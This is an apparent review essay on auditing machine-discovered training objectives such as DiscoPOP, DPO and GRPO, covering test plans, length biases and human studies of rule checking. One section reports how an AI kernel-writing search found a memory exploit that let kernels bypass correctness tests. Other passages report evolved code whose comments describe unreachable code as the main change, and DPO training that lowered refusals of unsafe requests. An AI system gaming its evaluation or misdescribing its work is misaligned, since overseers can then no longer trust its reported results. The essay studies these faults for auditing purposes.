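At β = 0.05, models trained with DiscoPOP are about as good as those trained with DPO on these tasks, and there is little evidence that they are better.

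### A test plan for code and networks

*EvoRank* (2026), a paper on evolving the programs that rank search results, recommends that a team first measure the noise of the evaluation it has the resources to run. The team should then check with one hand-built candidate that real effects exceed the noise, and rely on a held-out audit instead of the search's own scores. The same order suits an audit of a training objective. For a preference loss, the first step means training DPO perhaps ten times, changing only the random seed.

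The tests below need only the ability to run the objective, so they work the same way for code and for a network.

| Test | Failure it would reveal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Settings outside the search range | A constant that suits only one β, dataset or length of training | Combinations of settings that nobody tried |
| Several seeds | A lead smaller than the noise, or training that sometimes collapses | Collapses too rare to appear in the runs |
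| Another optimizer | Good results that depend on how one optimizer rescales its steps | Whether other batch sizes or learning rates matter |
| A small problem with a known answer | A push in the wrong direction, or a wrong resting point | How examples affect one another in a large model |
| Quantities that the fitness ignores | An improvement in the score that makes something else worse | Anything that nobody measured |

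The tester should vary β by at least a factor of ten in both directions and train for longer than the search did. New tasks are a harder test. Li and colleagues used each of four of their winning programs to train agents on eight other tasks. Three programs beat the baseline on six or seven tasks, but the fourth, evolved for a simulated two-legged walker, did so on only two. The researchers attribute its poor transfer to fixed step counts at which its behaviour changed. They could suggest this cause because they could read the program. The test would have shown a neural network's failure just as clearly, but it would not have suggested a cause. The step-count explanation is still a hypothesis, since nobody replaced those counts and ran the program again.

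**Seeds.** If training collapses in one run out of ten, three runs will all look healthy 73 percent of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collapse. The seeds have to change the training itself. In the IMDb experiment, Lu and colleagues averaged each result over ten rounds of reviews generated by the same trained model. This reduces the noise from sampling text but doesn't show whether a second training run would turn out the same way.

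**Optimizer.** AdamW divides out most of a gradient's size, so it can hide a badly scaled loss. Testing with plain gradient descent and a small learning rate would be especially informative for DiscoPOP. If most pairs settled in the valley near ρ = −2.37 with plain gradient descent, while runs with AdamW converged, the published results would depend on AdamW's longer steps. The tester should also train a DPO model with plain gradient descent for comparison, because that optimizer may train a language model badly with any loss.

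A preference loss can be tested on a problem with a known solution, such as a single prompt with two answers where 75 percent of the raters prefer the first. Only ρ is trained, and each step averages the loss over all the ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer should get a probability of 75 percent, which means βρ = ln 3, or ρ = 22.0 at β = 0.05. DPO reaches this value when ρ starts at zero.

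DiscoPOP does not match the raters' preference. With small steps, it stops at ρ ≈ −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 46 percent, so the model sides with the minority. If ρ starts at 2 instead, beyond the barrier, it stops at 26.7, or 79 percent. The first result follows from the reversed start. The second is a separate fault that exaggerates the raters' preference and is hard to spot in a plot of the loss on correctly labelled pairs. The test takes a few seconds on a laptop. For a reinforcement-learning rule, a choice between a few actions with known rewards would serve the same purpose.

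MT-Bench scores the answers a trained model writes, but doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to the answers in the preference data. A tester should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, on pairs kept out of training, because ρ can rise while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as the earlier DPO example showed. The comparison should again include DPO, since the chosen answer's probability may fall no more under the new loss than under DPO.

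Answer length deserves the same treatment. On summarization, PADLL had the highest win rate against human-chosen summaries, 88.5 percent, just ahead of DPO. Correcting for length lowered PADLL's rate to 76.1 percent and DPO's to 82.8 percent. Anyone who compared only the uncorrected rates would have picked PADLL, whose advantage seems to come largely from the length of its summaries.

### When evolved code exploits its evaluation

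All these tests assume that the evaluation measures what its designers intended. A search makes that assumption riskier because it tries many candidates and keeps those that score well, including any that do so because of a fault in the evaluation.

This happened to Sakana AI, which released the DiscoPOP model, in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which language models write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out neural-network operations on Nvidia graphics chips. The system compared each kernel's output with that of a reference program, timed the kernels that passed, and asked the language models for faster versions. The paper reported a kernel at least as fast as the standard one for 186 of 250 operations, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times.

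According to the company, the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness test. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, who had helped test the kernels, with discovering the exploit, and say they have since made the evaluation more robust. They write that it occurred in "a small percentage of cases", while the company's statement, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401* and by the news site Hackster, says "a number of cases". Hackster's article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), adds that outside analysts had failed to reproduce the claimed speed-ups.

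It is hard to say how much readable code helped. Sakana AI published about 30,000 kernels, so outsiders could read them as well as run them. Clark writes that the user "examined" some of the kernels, while the company speaks of testing, and neither account shows how much reading the code contributed compared with running it. Lange and colleagues say they check their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for "exploitative/trivial CUDA code", but not clearly whether they did so before the user found the fault. If they did, they missed it despite both reading and testing the code.

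One reason reading might fail is that the exploit depended on the evaluation code as well as the kernel. A person who read only the kernel could have seen an odd use of memory without knowing that it would defeat the check. An independent test does not require that knowledge, because it only has to compute the right output separately and compare it with the kernel's output.

Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, combines the two approaches. It presents a benchmark with more varied test conditions and uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels before the rest run on hardware.

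Discovered losses are harder to check than kernels, whose output a tester can compare with a reference. A new loss is supposed to give different values from the old one, so the tester can't reject it for doing so and has to judge it by the models it trains.

Li and colleagues found no exploit in the closest 2026 case with discovered losses and rewards. The programs they evolved can change the reward signal an agent learns from, but a separate evaluation scores the trained agent on the task's original reward. The researchers read every winning program for reward hacking. They also reloaded each one and compared it with the starting program to check that the evolved parts were in use. They describe all 26 winners as non-degenerate.

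They found a fault in one of their fitness scales. In MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, the lowest possible return is −200. The baseline agent got −200 with every seed, and the scale converted this into a fitness of 0.908, when it should have been near the bottom of the scale. The evolved program's agents reached the goal in eight runs out of ten and scored only 0.937. Any program would have looked good on that scale. An auditor can catch this kind of error before a search begins by scoring an agent that is known to fail.

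## What expert readers of short objectives have missed

Lu and colleagues misstated the sign of the DiscoPOP loss's starting slope, even though the formula is only one line long. This is a single case, and the loss was new. The hand-designed objectives DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a rule for training language models by reinforcement learning) are a better test of how much experts notice, because both are short and public, and many researchers have trained models with them. Each has a side effect that a few lines of algebra reveal, yet researchers took more than a year to explain it.

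### DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

As the earlier DPO example showed, the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30. Then ρ rises from 0 to 20, and with β at 0.05 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to give the answer the rater preferred.

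The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of the chosen answers falls even though the loss goes down. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

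Whether displacement happens depends on how far the two answers share the model's weights. If the chosen answer's log-probability could change on its own, DPO would always raise it. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

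g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋.

If the two gradients overlap enough, this is negative and the chosen answer becomes less likely. The change in ρ is proportional to the squared length of g₊ − g₋, which is never negative, so the loss still falls.

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to how language models score tokens. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each token's score is the product of that vector and the token's own vector. To raise one token's score relative to another's, training moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

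An invented example with three tokens shows where the probability can go. The first coordinate of each token's vector represents how negative the word is, and the second represents whether it refers to time. The model should learn to prefer "No" to "Never".

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 60% | 21% |
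| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 30% | 78% |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −1), so training makes the hidden vector less negative and less related to time. This lowers the score of "Never" most, but it also lowers the score of "No" and raises the score of "Yes". Moving the hidden vector by exactly (−1, −1) raises ρ by 2, so the DPO loss falls as intended.

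Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes".

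### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal, and a separate reward model broke ties.

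After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell similarly on prompts kept out of training. A trade-off with helpfulness is an unlikely explanation, because the data gave the models no incentive to be helpful.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs, like training on "No" against "Never", teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another and may make it less likely to refuse at all. An auditor who read the loss and spot-checked the labels would have found nothing wrong, because the labels never ranked a non-refusal above a refusal.

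Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score to predict which pairs cause displacement. The score sums the model's hidden vectors along each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. This is the earlier expression with g₊ and g₋, with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, and sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the chosen answers' log-probability. The edit distance between the answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

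In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the chosen answer also prevented it, but filtering the data, which left the loss unchanged, raised refusal rates more.

Researchers saw the problem in training runs before anyone had explained it. Razin and colleagues cite six papers from 2024, the year after DPO appeared, that reported chosen answers losing probability. Some of those papers attributed this to the model's limited capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. But Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had skipped the supervised stage, so none of these causes is necessary.

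Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign. Their refusal data, in which most prompts have two similar answers, are close to a worst case, so the experiments don't show that DPO usually does harm. But such data arise naturally when a developer samples both answers from a model that already behaves fairly well.

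### GRPO punishes long wrong answers less per token

GRPO trains a model by comparing its answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this advantage. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each answer, dividing by the answer's length, and then averages over the group.

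Dividing by length spreads the same total penalty over more tokens. If half the answers in a group are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token then gets −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, and omits the division by the standard deviation. The table uses a constant of 1,000.

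| Answer | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0005 |

The GRPO column can also be read as a reward for the whole answer. With a large group, and before any clipping applies, GRPO has the same gradient as ordinary policy-gradient training in which each answer's reward is its advantage divided by its length. This reward is highest for short right answers and lowest for short wrong ones, so a model that is going to be wrong gets a higher reward by writing more.

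Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are, so GRPO gives the harder question about 1.5 times as much weight. A question with seven right answers gets the same extra weight, because its standard deviation is also 0.33.

### Measurements and a dispute over their cause

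Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in a February 2024 paper. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, which researchers often interpreted as a sign that the model was learning to reason and to check its own work. Liu and colleagues published their derivation in March 2025 and argued that some of the increase in length might come from the objective.

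To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with each rule. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. These results fit the derivation, but the correction removes two divisions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the division by length.

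*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias. It also compares two models trained by a simpler method, one on right answers only and one on both right and wrong answers. The second model wrote longer answers, as the derivation predicts.

By 2026, researchers disagreed about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The formula supports part of this argument. If half the answers are right, lengthening all answers from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the value for each right answer by 0.009 and raises it for each wrong answer by the same amount. These changes also cancel at other success rates, because the advantages in a group always average zero.

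However, they cancel only if right and wrong answers grow together. A model that can lengthen only its wrong answers, perhaps by continuing to write after its reasoning has gone wrong, still gains by doing so. The formula therefore predicts that the gap in length between right and wrong answers will grow, but that average length will rise only if wrong answers grow more than right ones shrink.

The measurements of this gap are suggestive but weak. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base is trained with GRPO's averaging, its wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones. This could also happen without any bias, since a model may write more on hard questions and get them wrong more often. *R²PO* (2026) compares an early GRPO model with a later one. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers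 stayed at 212. This is the predicted direction, but the test had only 100 questions, and the right answers did not get shorter.

The bias does not necessarily affect a study's other conclusions either. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on right answers with training on wrong ones. The bias could easily distort this comparison, but repeating the experiments with the corrected objective gave the same pattern of performance.

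### The same division in code and in later objectives

Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source programs for training language models with PPO. The PPO formula adds up the terms for an answer's tokens without dividing by the answer's length, but all five programs divided by it. This mismatch was older than GRPO. An auditor who checked only the published formula would have missed the length bias that affected every model trained with those programs.

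Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried over the division by length from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so the same line of code changes the incentive. A reader who recognised it as a familiar averaging step would have had little reason to check it.

Division by length has since caused trouble in another objective, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). GSPO replaces the policy ratio of each token with one ratio for the whole answer, then takes the nth root of that ratio, where n is the number of tokens. Suppose an update makes every token in an answer about 1 percent more likely. A 100-token answer becomes 2.7 times more likely and a 1,000-token answer about 22,000 times more likely, yet GSPO assigns both a ratio of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026), which credits Shen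 and colleagues with identifying this bias, explains that the root reduces variance but makes the correction for outdated samples depend on length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* adds that GSPO keeps GRPO's original length bias, which has a stronger effect in GSPO.

### Whether a readable formula made repair easier

Supporters of symbolic objectives can reply that, once researchers suspected a fault, the formula helped them find and fix it quickly. This is largely true for GRPO, where Liu and colleagues identified the two divisions responsible and removed them. DAPO, another objective from March 2025, deals with the length problem differently, by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, calls the two faults "quiet biases" and describes the repaired versions as GRPO with one or two terms changed.

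If GRPO had been a neural network, an engineer could still have found the length effect by giving it answers that differed only in length. Removing the effect would have been harder, because the network would have had no single division to delete.

The reply is less convincing for DPO, where the fault depends on how the model represents the two answers. An auditor can see from the formula that the chosen answer can lose probability, but also needs the model and the data to tell which pairs will cause this.

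| Objective | What the formula shows | How the problem came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (2023) | The loss can fall while both answers lose probability | Researchers saw chosen answers lose probability in training in 2024, and a derivation later explained why | Filter the data or add an imitation term |
| GRPO (February 2024) | Each token's weight shrinks as the answer gets longer | Researchers saw answers grow in training but often credited better reasoning; a derivation in March 2025 identified the bias | Remove two divisions |
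| PPO programs (before GRPO) | Nothing, because the division is only in the code | Liu and colleagues compared the code with the formula in 2025 | Divide by a constant |

In the first two cases, the symptom appeared in training before anyone derived its cause. The growing length of answers under GRPO also shows that people can see a symptom and still misread it if it has an attractive explanation.

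### Experiments on people who check formal rules

These histories do not show how often readers miss a fault, because nobody recorded how many people looked for one. Controlled experiments can measure that rate, but the available ones use other kinds of rules.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a rule that limited the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rule.

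Participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. But half of the rules in the question pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, more than the average participant.

Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one plan that won. An auditor with this habit would approve a loss function after finding a few inputs on which it pushes the model in the right direction.

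Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rule as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods improved it only modestly. The 13 participants who were familiar with them were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The experiment was limited because the task was new to everyone, mistakes had no serious consequences, and experts in formal methods rarely check rules by hand. In earlier studies, trained readers did better on easier tasks. Siu and colleagues recount that students in a specification course correctly interpreted 89 percent of the symbols in another formal language, but only 79 percent of its logical implications and 63 percent of its incomplete operations.

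Length may matter too. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but their rules had only 17 to 49 symbols. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

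### Experts who wrote the wrong reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied a problem closer to auditing a training objective. Thirty people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent was meant to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

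Sixteen of the 30 (53 percent) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each submitted reward and comparing its result with the best possible one. Most of the failures appeared only when food and water were far apart. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the submissions were valid.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and +1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent can keep collecting 0.3 by standing at the water, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

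Booth and colleagues say the main cause was that participants judged each state separately, as 83 percent did at some point. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, but only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up. Judging a preference loss by its value instead of its slope is a related mistake.

Trial and error did not reliably correct these mistakes and caused others. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards of 22 participants who had each tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. For 15 of them, an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one algorithm, while the submitted reward scored about 1,000.

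The study covers one small task, and the participants wrote rewards instead of checking someone else's. Reviewers with more time might have caught more of the errors. Still, about half of these experts got a reward made of four numbers wrong, and that reward is simpler than any of the discovered objectives discussed so far.

### When visible workings hide a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared readable and hidden versions of the same model. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight features.

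People who saw a two-feature formula for apartment prices were better at predicting its output but not at catching its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

The exception was the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, the disadvantage disappeared when participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

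The experiment tested whether laypeople would correct single predictions from one model, which is a different task from auditing a rule. It also contains some evidence in favour of readable models. The researchers designed the misleading apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. They write that this analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. Readable form helped the people looking for a failure but not those trying to use the model.

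### What the experiments suggest for auditors

Some of the remedies can carry over to training objectives. An auditor could write down which way each training step should push before looking at the formula, as participants in the third apartment experiment made their own estimates first. To counter people's tendency to approve, Siu and colleagues propose asking which of several rules is valid instead of whether one rule is. For a loss, this could mean showing the auditor the real formula mixed with copies that contain a deliberate sign error.

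Seeing examples of what a rule permits may also help readers. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that takes a signal temporal logic formula and generates a signal that satisfies it, so the writer can check whether the formula means what they intended. Its developers found it useful despite their background in logic, but they did not test it in a controlled study. A similar tool for DPO could show two models with the same loss, one in which the chosen answer had become more probable and one in which it had become less probable.

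None of these experiments asked people to audit a discovered loss. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers DiscoPOP and similar formulas, half of them with a reversed starting slope, and asking which answer the first training step favours. A second group could answer the same question from plots of the loss alone. Comparing the groups would show how much the formula helps.

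## Choosing between code and a network

Anyone who commissions a search has to choose the form of its result before knowing how well each form will perform. Goldie and colleagues searched for the same reinforcement-learning rules in several forms, so their results give some idea of how choosing a readable form affects performance. They did not test whether readable rules are easier to audit, but they printed their programs, and a few lines of algebra reveal faults in some of them.

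### The same rules in several forms

The comparison starts from three existing designs: Learned Policy Optimisation, a drift network without memory; Learned Policy Gradient, which has memory; and OPEN, a learned optimizer from 2024. For each weight in an agent's network, OPEN receives the weight, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient. It also receives training progress, the weight's depth in the network, and the dormancy of the neuron the weight feeds (that neuron's share of its layer's activity). Goldie and colleagues tested OPEN with and without memory, as well as a reduced version, No Features, which receives only the weight, the gradient and the averages.

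Goldie and colleagues tried up to five methods on each design. One tunes a network's weights directly. Three others fit a network of the same size, a network half as wide, or a formula to the finished network's outputs. In the last method, OpenAI's o3-mini writes code, receives a score and tries again, as GPT-4 did in the DiscoPOP search. They did not try evolving programs through random changes. The Lion search evaluated about 30,000 functions per run, and in reinforcement learning each evaluation needs a simulation that takes a lot of compute.

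Most searches trained agents either on Ant, a simulated robot, or on four simplified Atari games called MinAtar. The researchers then tested the rules on ten tasks: those five, three other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game.

| Rule | Inputs | Network | Distilled formula | Code from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Policy Optimisation | Policy ratio and advantage | Good | About as good as the network | Worse on the search tasks, best on new ones |
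| No Features | 8 | Failed when searched on Ant | Weak; NaN on new tasks after the MinAtar search | Best |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Good | Failed; NaN on new tasks after the MinAtar search | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Good on the search tasks, weaker on new ones | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| Learned Policy Gradient | 19, with memory | Worked | Not tried | Not tried |

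Code did well on new tasks partly because it stayed close to PPO and Adam, which people had already refined on many tasks. The optimizer code also benefited because the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for every test environment, which amounts to a small extra search on the test tasks.

Both readable forms failed with OPEN's 20 inputs. The formulas became almost constant, and o3-mini could not make good use of the extra inputs even when given a description of each. The successful code for OPEN with memory was a slight variation on Adam that used only one of those inputs to change how it combined the gradients.

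Goldie and colleagues didn't try to distil the rules with memory. An earlier study had distilled an optimizer with memory by giving the formula the last 20 values of its single input. The same approach would need 19 × 20 = 380 variables for Learned Policy Gradient and 400 for OPEN. Goldie and colleagues judged such a search computationally infeasible, which is a reasonable estimate, though they didn't test it experimentally.

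They also had no code for Learned Policy Gradient, because their method has to start from a known algorithm and nobody has hand-written a rule for prediction vectors without a fixed meaning. Newer searches often start from known algorithms too. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) begins with standard implementations of the game-playing algorithms it modifies.

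Each search ran only once. The 16 random seeds behind each test score vary the agents' training but not the search, so a second search might have found a better or worse rule. Li and colleagues did repeat some of their searches three times. On a fitness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the winning score ranged from 0.001 to 0.156, depending on the task and the search method. Small differences between the forms may therefore be due to chance. The failure of both readable forms on OPEN is more convincing because it happened in both the Ant and MinAtar searches.

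### Readability ratings and the printed programs

Goldie and colleagues rate the interpretability of o3-mini's code as good, distilled formulas as medium, and networks as bad. These ratings are subjective, and they did not ask any readers to carry out an audit. They argue that o3-mini explains its code in plain text, while fitted constants obscure what a formula does. Both reasons concern how easy a rule is to follow, which the printed programs suggest is a poor guide to how easy it is to verify.

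One distilled formula replaces the drift network found on Ant. With the signs simplified, its penalty is

(tanh(tanh²(log r)) + (0.99 · log r)²) / D,

where D is the larger of tanh(0.19 · |A|) and max(0.50 − A, 1 − r, 0.53)/1.28.

This penalty is hard to read, but the proof that it meets the three mirror learning conditions is short. D is at least 0.53/1.28, or 0.41, and the numerator is never negative, so the penalty is never negative. The logarithm is zero at r = 1 and appears only in squares, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. The proof uses the signs of the constants and hardly depends on their exact values. The agent's objective peaks at a ratio of about 1.13 for an advantage of 1, and at about 1.01 for an advantage of 0.1. PPO allows a ratio of 1.2 in both cases.

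The formula distilled after the MinAtar search looks equally opaque and also has six fitted constants, but it fails the same check. At r = 1 with an advantage of 1, its penalty has a slope of 0.57 instead of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The fault may matter little in practice, since the advantage still outweighs the penalty and the net slope of 0.43 has the right sign.

The code that o3-mini wrote in its MinAtar search is much easier to read. With x = log(r)/ε, its penalty is

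max(0, A · (x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2))).

The bracket is never negative, so if A is negative, the product is never positive and the penalty is zero at every ratio. PPO's penalty for halving the probability of an action with an advantage of −1 is 0.3, but under this rule it is zero. An agent can keep cutting the probability of an action that looks bad in one batch for as long as it trains on that batch. The mirror learning conditions allow this because they permit a penalty of zero. Goldie and colleagues describe this program and the one from the Ant search as very similar, but the Ant program penalises large moves for both signs of the advantage.

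A simple test for an optimizer is to flip the sign of the current gradient and all past gradients. With Lion, Adam or plain gradient descent, the step also changes sign, apart from weight decay. All four distilled optimizers fail this test. The OPEN formula from the Ant search returns −0.00041 plus random noise, and the gradients affect only the size of the noise. The OPEN formula from the MinAtar search gives larger steps for larger gradients, but always in the same direction apart from noise.

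The No Features formula from the MinAtar search can't return a negative number. With small gradients, it returns about 0.0015 for every weight. A training run on Ant has about 187,500 steps, so unless other code recentres the output, every weight would drift by roughly 280. That may be why this formula produced NaN on new tasks. Checking the output for small gradients doesn't require source code, so the same test would work equally well on a network.

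The code for OPEN from the Ant search has numbered, commented steps but two serious faults. One is that it multiplies each update by 1 minus the weight's depth. The prompt defined depth as 1 in the final layer, so that layer, which produces the agent's actions, never learns.

The program also divides by the neuron's dormancy plus 0.0000001. Neurons in the MinAtar agents can be silent, with a dormancy of zero. At the learning rate used for the game Asterix, the program's small noise term alone would then move a first-layer weight by about 52,000 in one step. Either fault could explain much of the failure, and a reader can find both by substituting the extreme values of each input.

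A reader also has to know what the inputs are. The code for OPEN with memory treats the average labelled 0.1 as fast-changing and the one labelled 0.9 as slow, but the formula in the prompt implies the opposite. The prompt's example of Adam matches the code, so the formula is probably wrong, though only the surrounding program could show which is right.

### Five functions that share a memory

Li and colleagues work with longer programs. They divide a reinforcement-learning program into five functions that a language model can rewrite. These functions encode the observation, set the target for the value estimate, calculate the loss for that estimate, calculate the loss for the policy, and add an exploration bonus to the reward. Each function receives the current step and the total number of steps, and can read and write a shared store of values that lasts through training.

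The search edits one function at a time, then several together. It screens about 230 candidates with short runs and trains only five at full length, which takes about 87 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 1,330. It covers 26 combinations of a task and a starting algorithm. Seventeen start from SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard rule that keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one), five from PPO and four from DQN. The average return rose in all 26, with median gains of 40 percent for SAC, 84 percent for PPO and 32 percent for DQN.

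Most of these averages use three seeds. When Li and colleagues started from stronger public SAC programs on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6 percent, and they report that six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread of the seeds. By the same calculation, 11 of the main 26 combinations had gains smaller than their spread. Since every average rose, the search very probably finds real improvements, but for many individual programs there is little evidence that the added complexity helps.

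Readable code lets people compare programs. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 26 winners had replaced the squared error in the value loss with a robust loss, which grows more slowly for large errors. They present this as convergence between independent searches, but all the candidates came from language-model proposals and robust losses are well known, so the pattern may partly reflect what language models tend to suggest. Similar features can also have opposite effects. Many SAC winners gradually change how they combine the two value estimates, but programs for walking usually become more cautious over time, while those for robot arms and driving usually become less so.

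The paper prints one of the robust losses in simplified form. Its slope is proportional to the error e (the estimate minus its target) up to a threshold δ and constant beyond it. The program multiplies the slope by τ for overestimates and by 1 − τ for underestimates, where τ is between 0.55 and 0.75. An auditor can still prove that each step pushes the estimate towards its target, because the slope always has the same sign as e. The auditor can also prove that if the target alternates evenly between values d above and d below its mean, and the errors stay under the threshold, the estimate settles between 0.1d and 0.5d below the mean.

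The memory complicates the analysis only slightly, because δ follows a running average of the larger errors. Li and colleagues say this program's parameters "auto-calibrate to each task", which is true of δ but not of τ. If all rewards are 100 times larger, δ eventually grows by the same factor and the slope stays the same. But τ depends on the difference between the current disagreement of the two value estimates and its running average, with no rescaling. A difference of 0.05 gives a τ of 0.65, and a difference of 5 gives almost 0.75. The loss is therefore more lopsided in tasks with larger rewards.

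### Checks on longer programs

Li and colleagues reload each winner to rule out silent fallbacks, in which the loader fails to find an evolved function and the training program uses the original instead. The new code would then get the old code's score.

However, a winning objective can contain new code that never runs. The winner for LunarLander, a task about landing a spacecraft, includes an adaptive discount in a branch that the DQN trainer never reaches. Three of the four DQN winners have comments that describe unreachable code as the main change. Li and colleagues found these cases by reading the code. A tool that records which lines run during training would also find them, without an expert.

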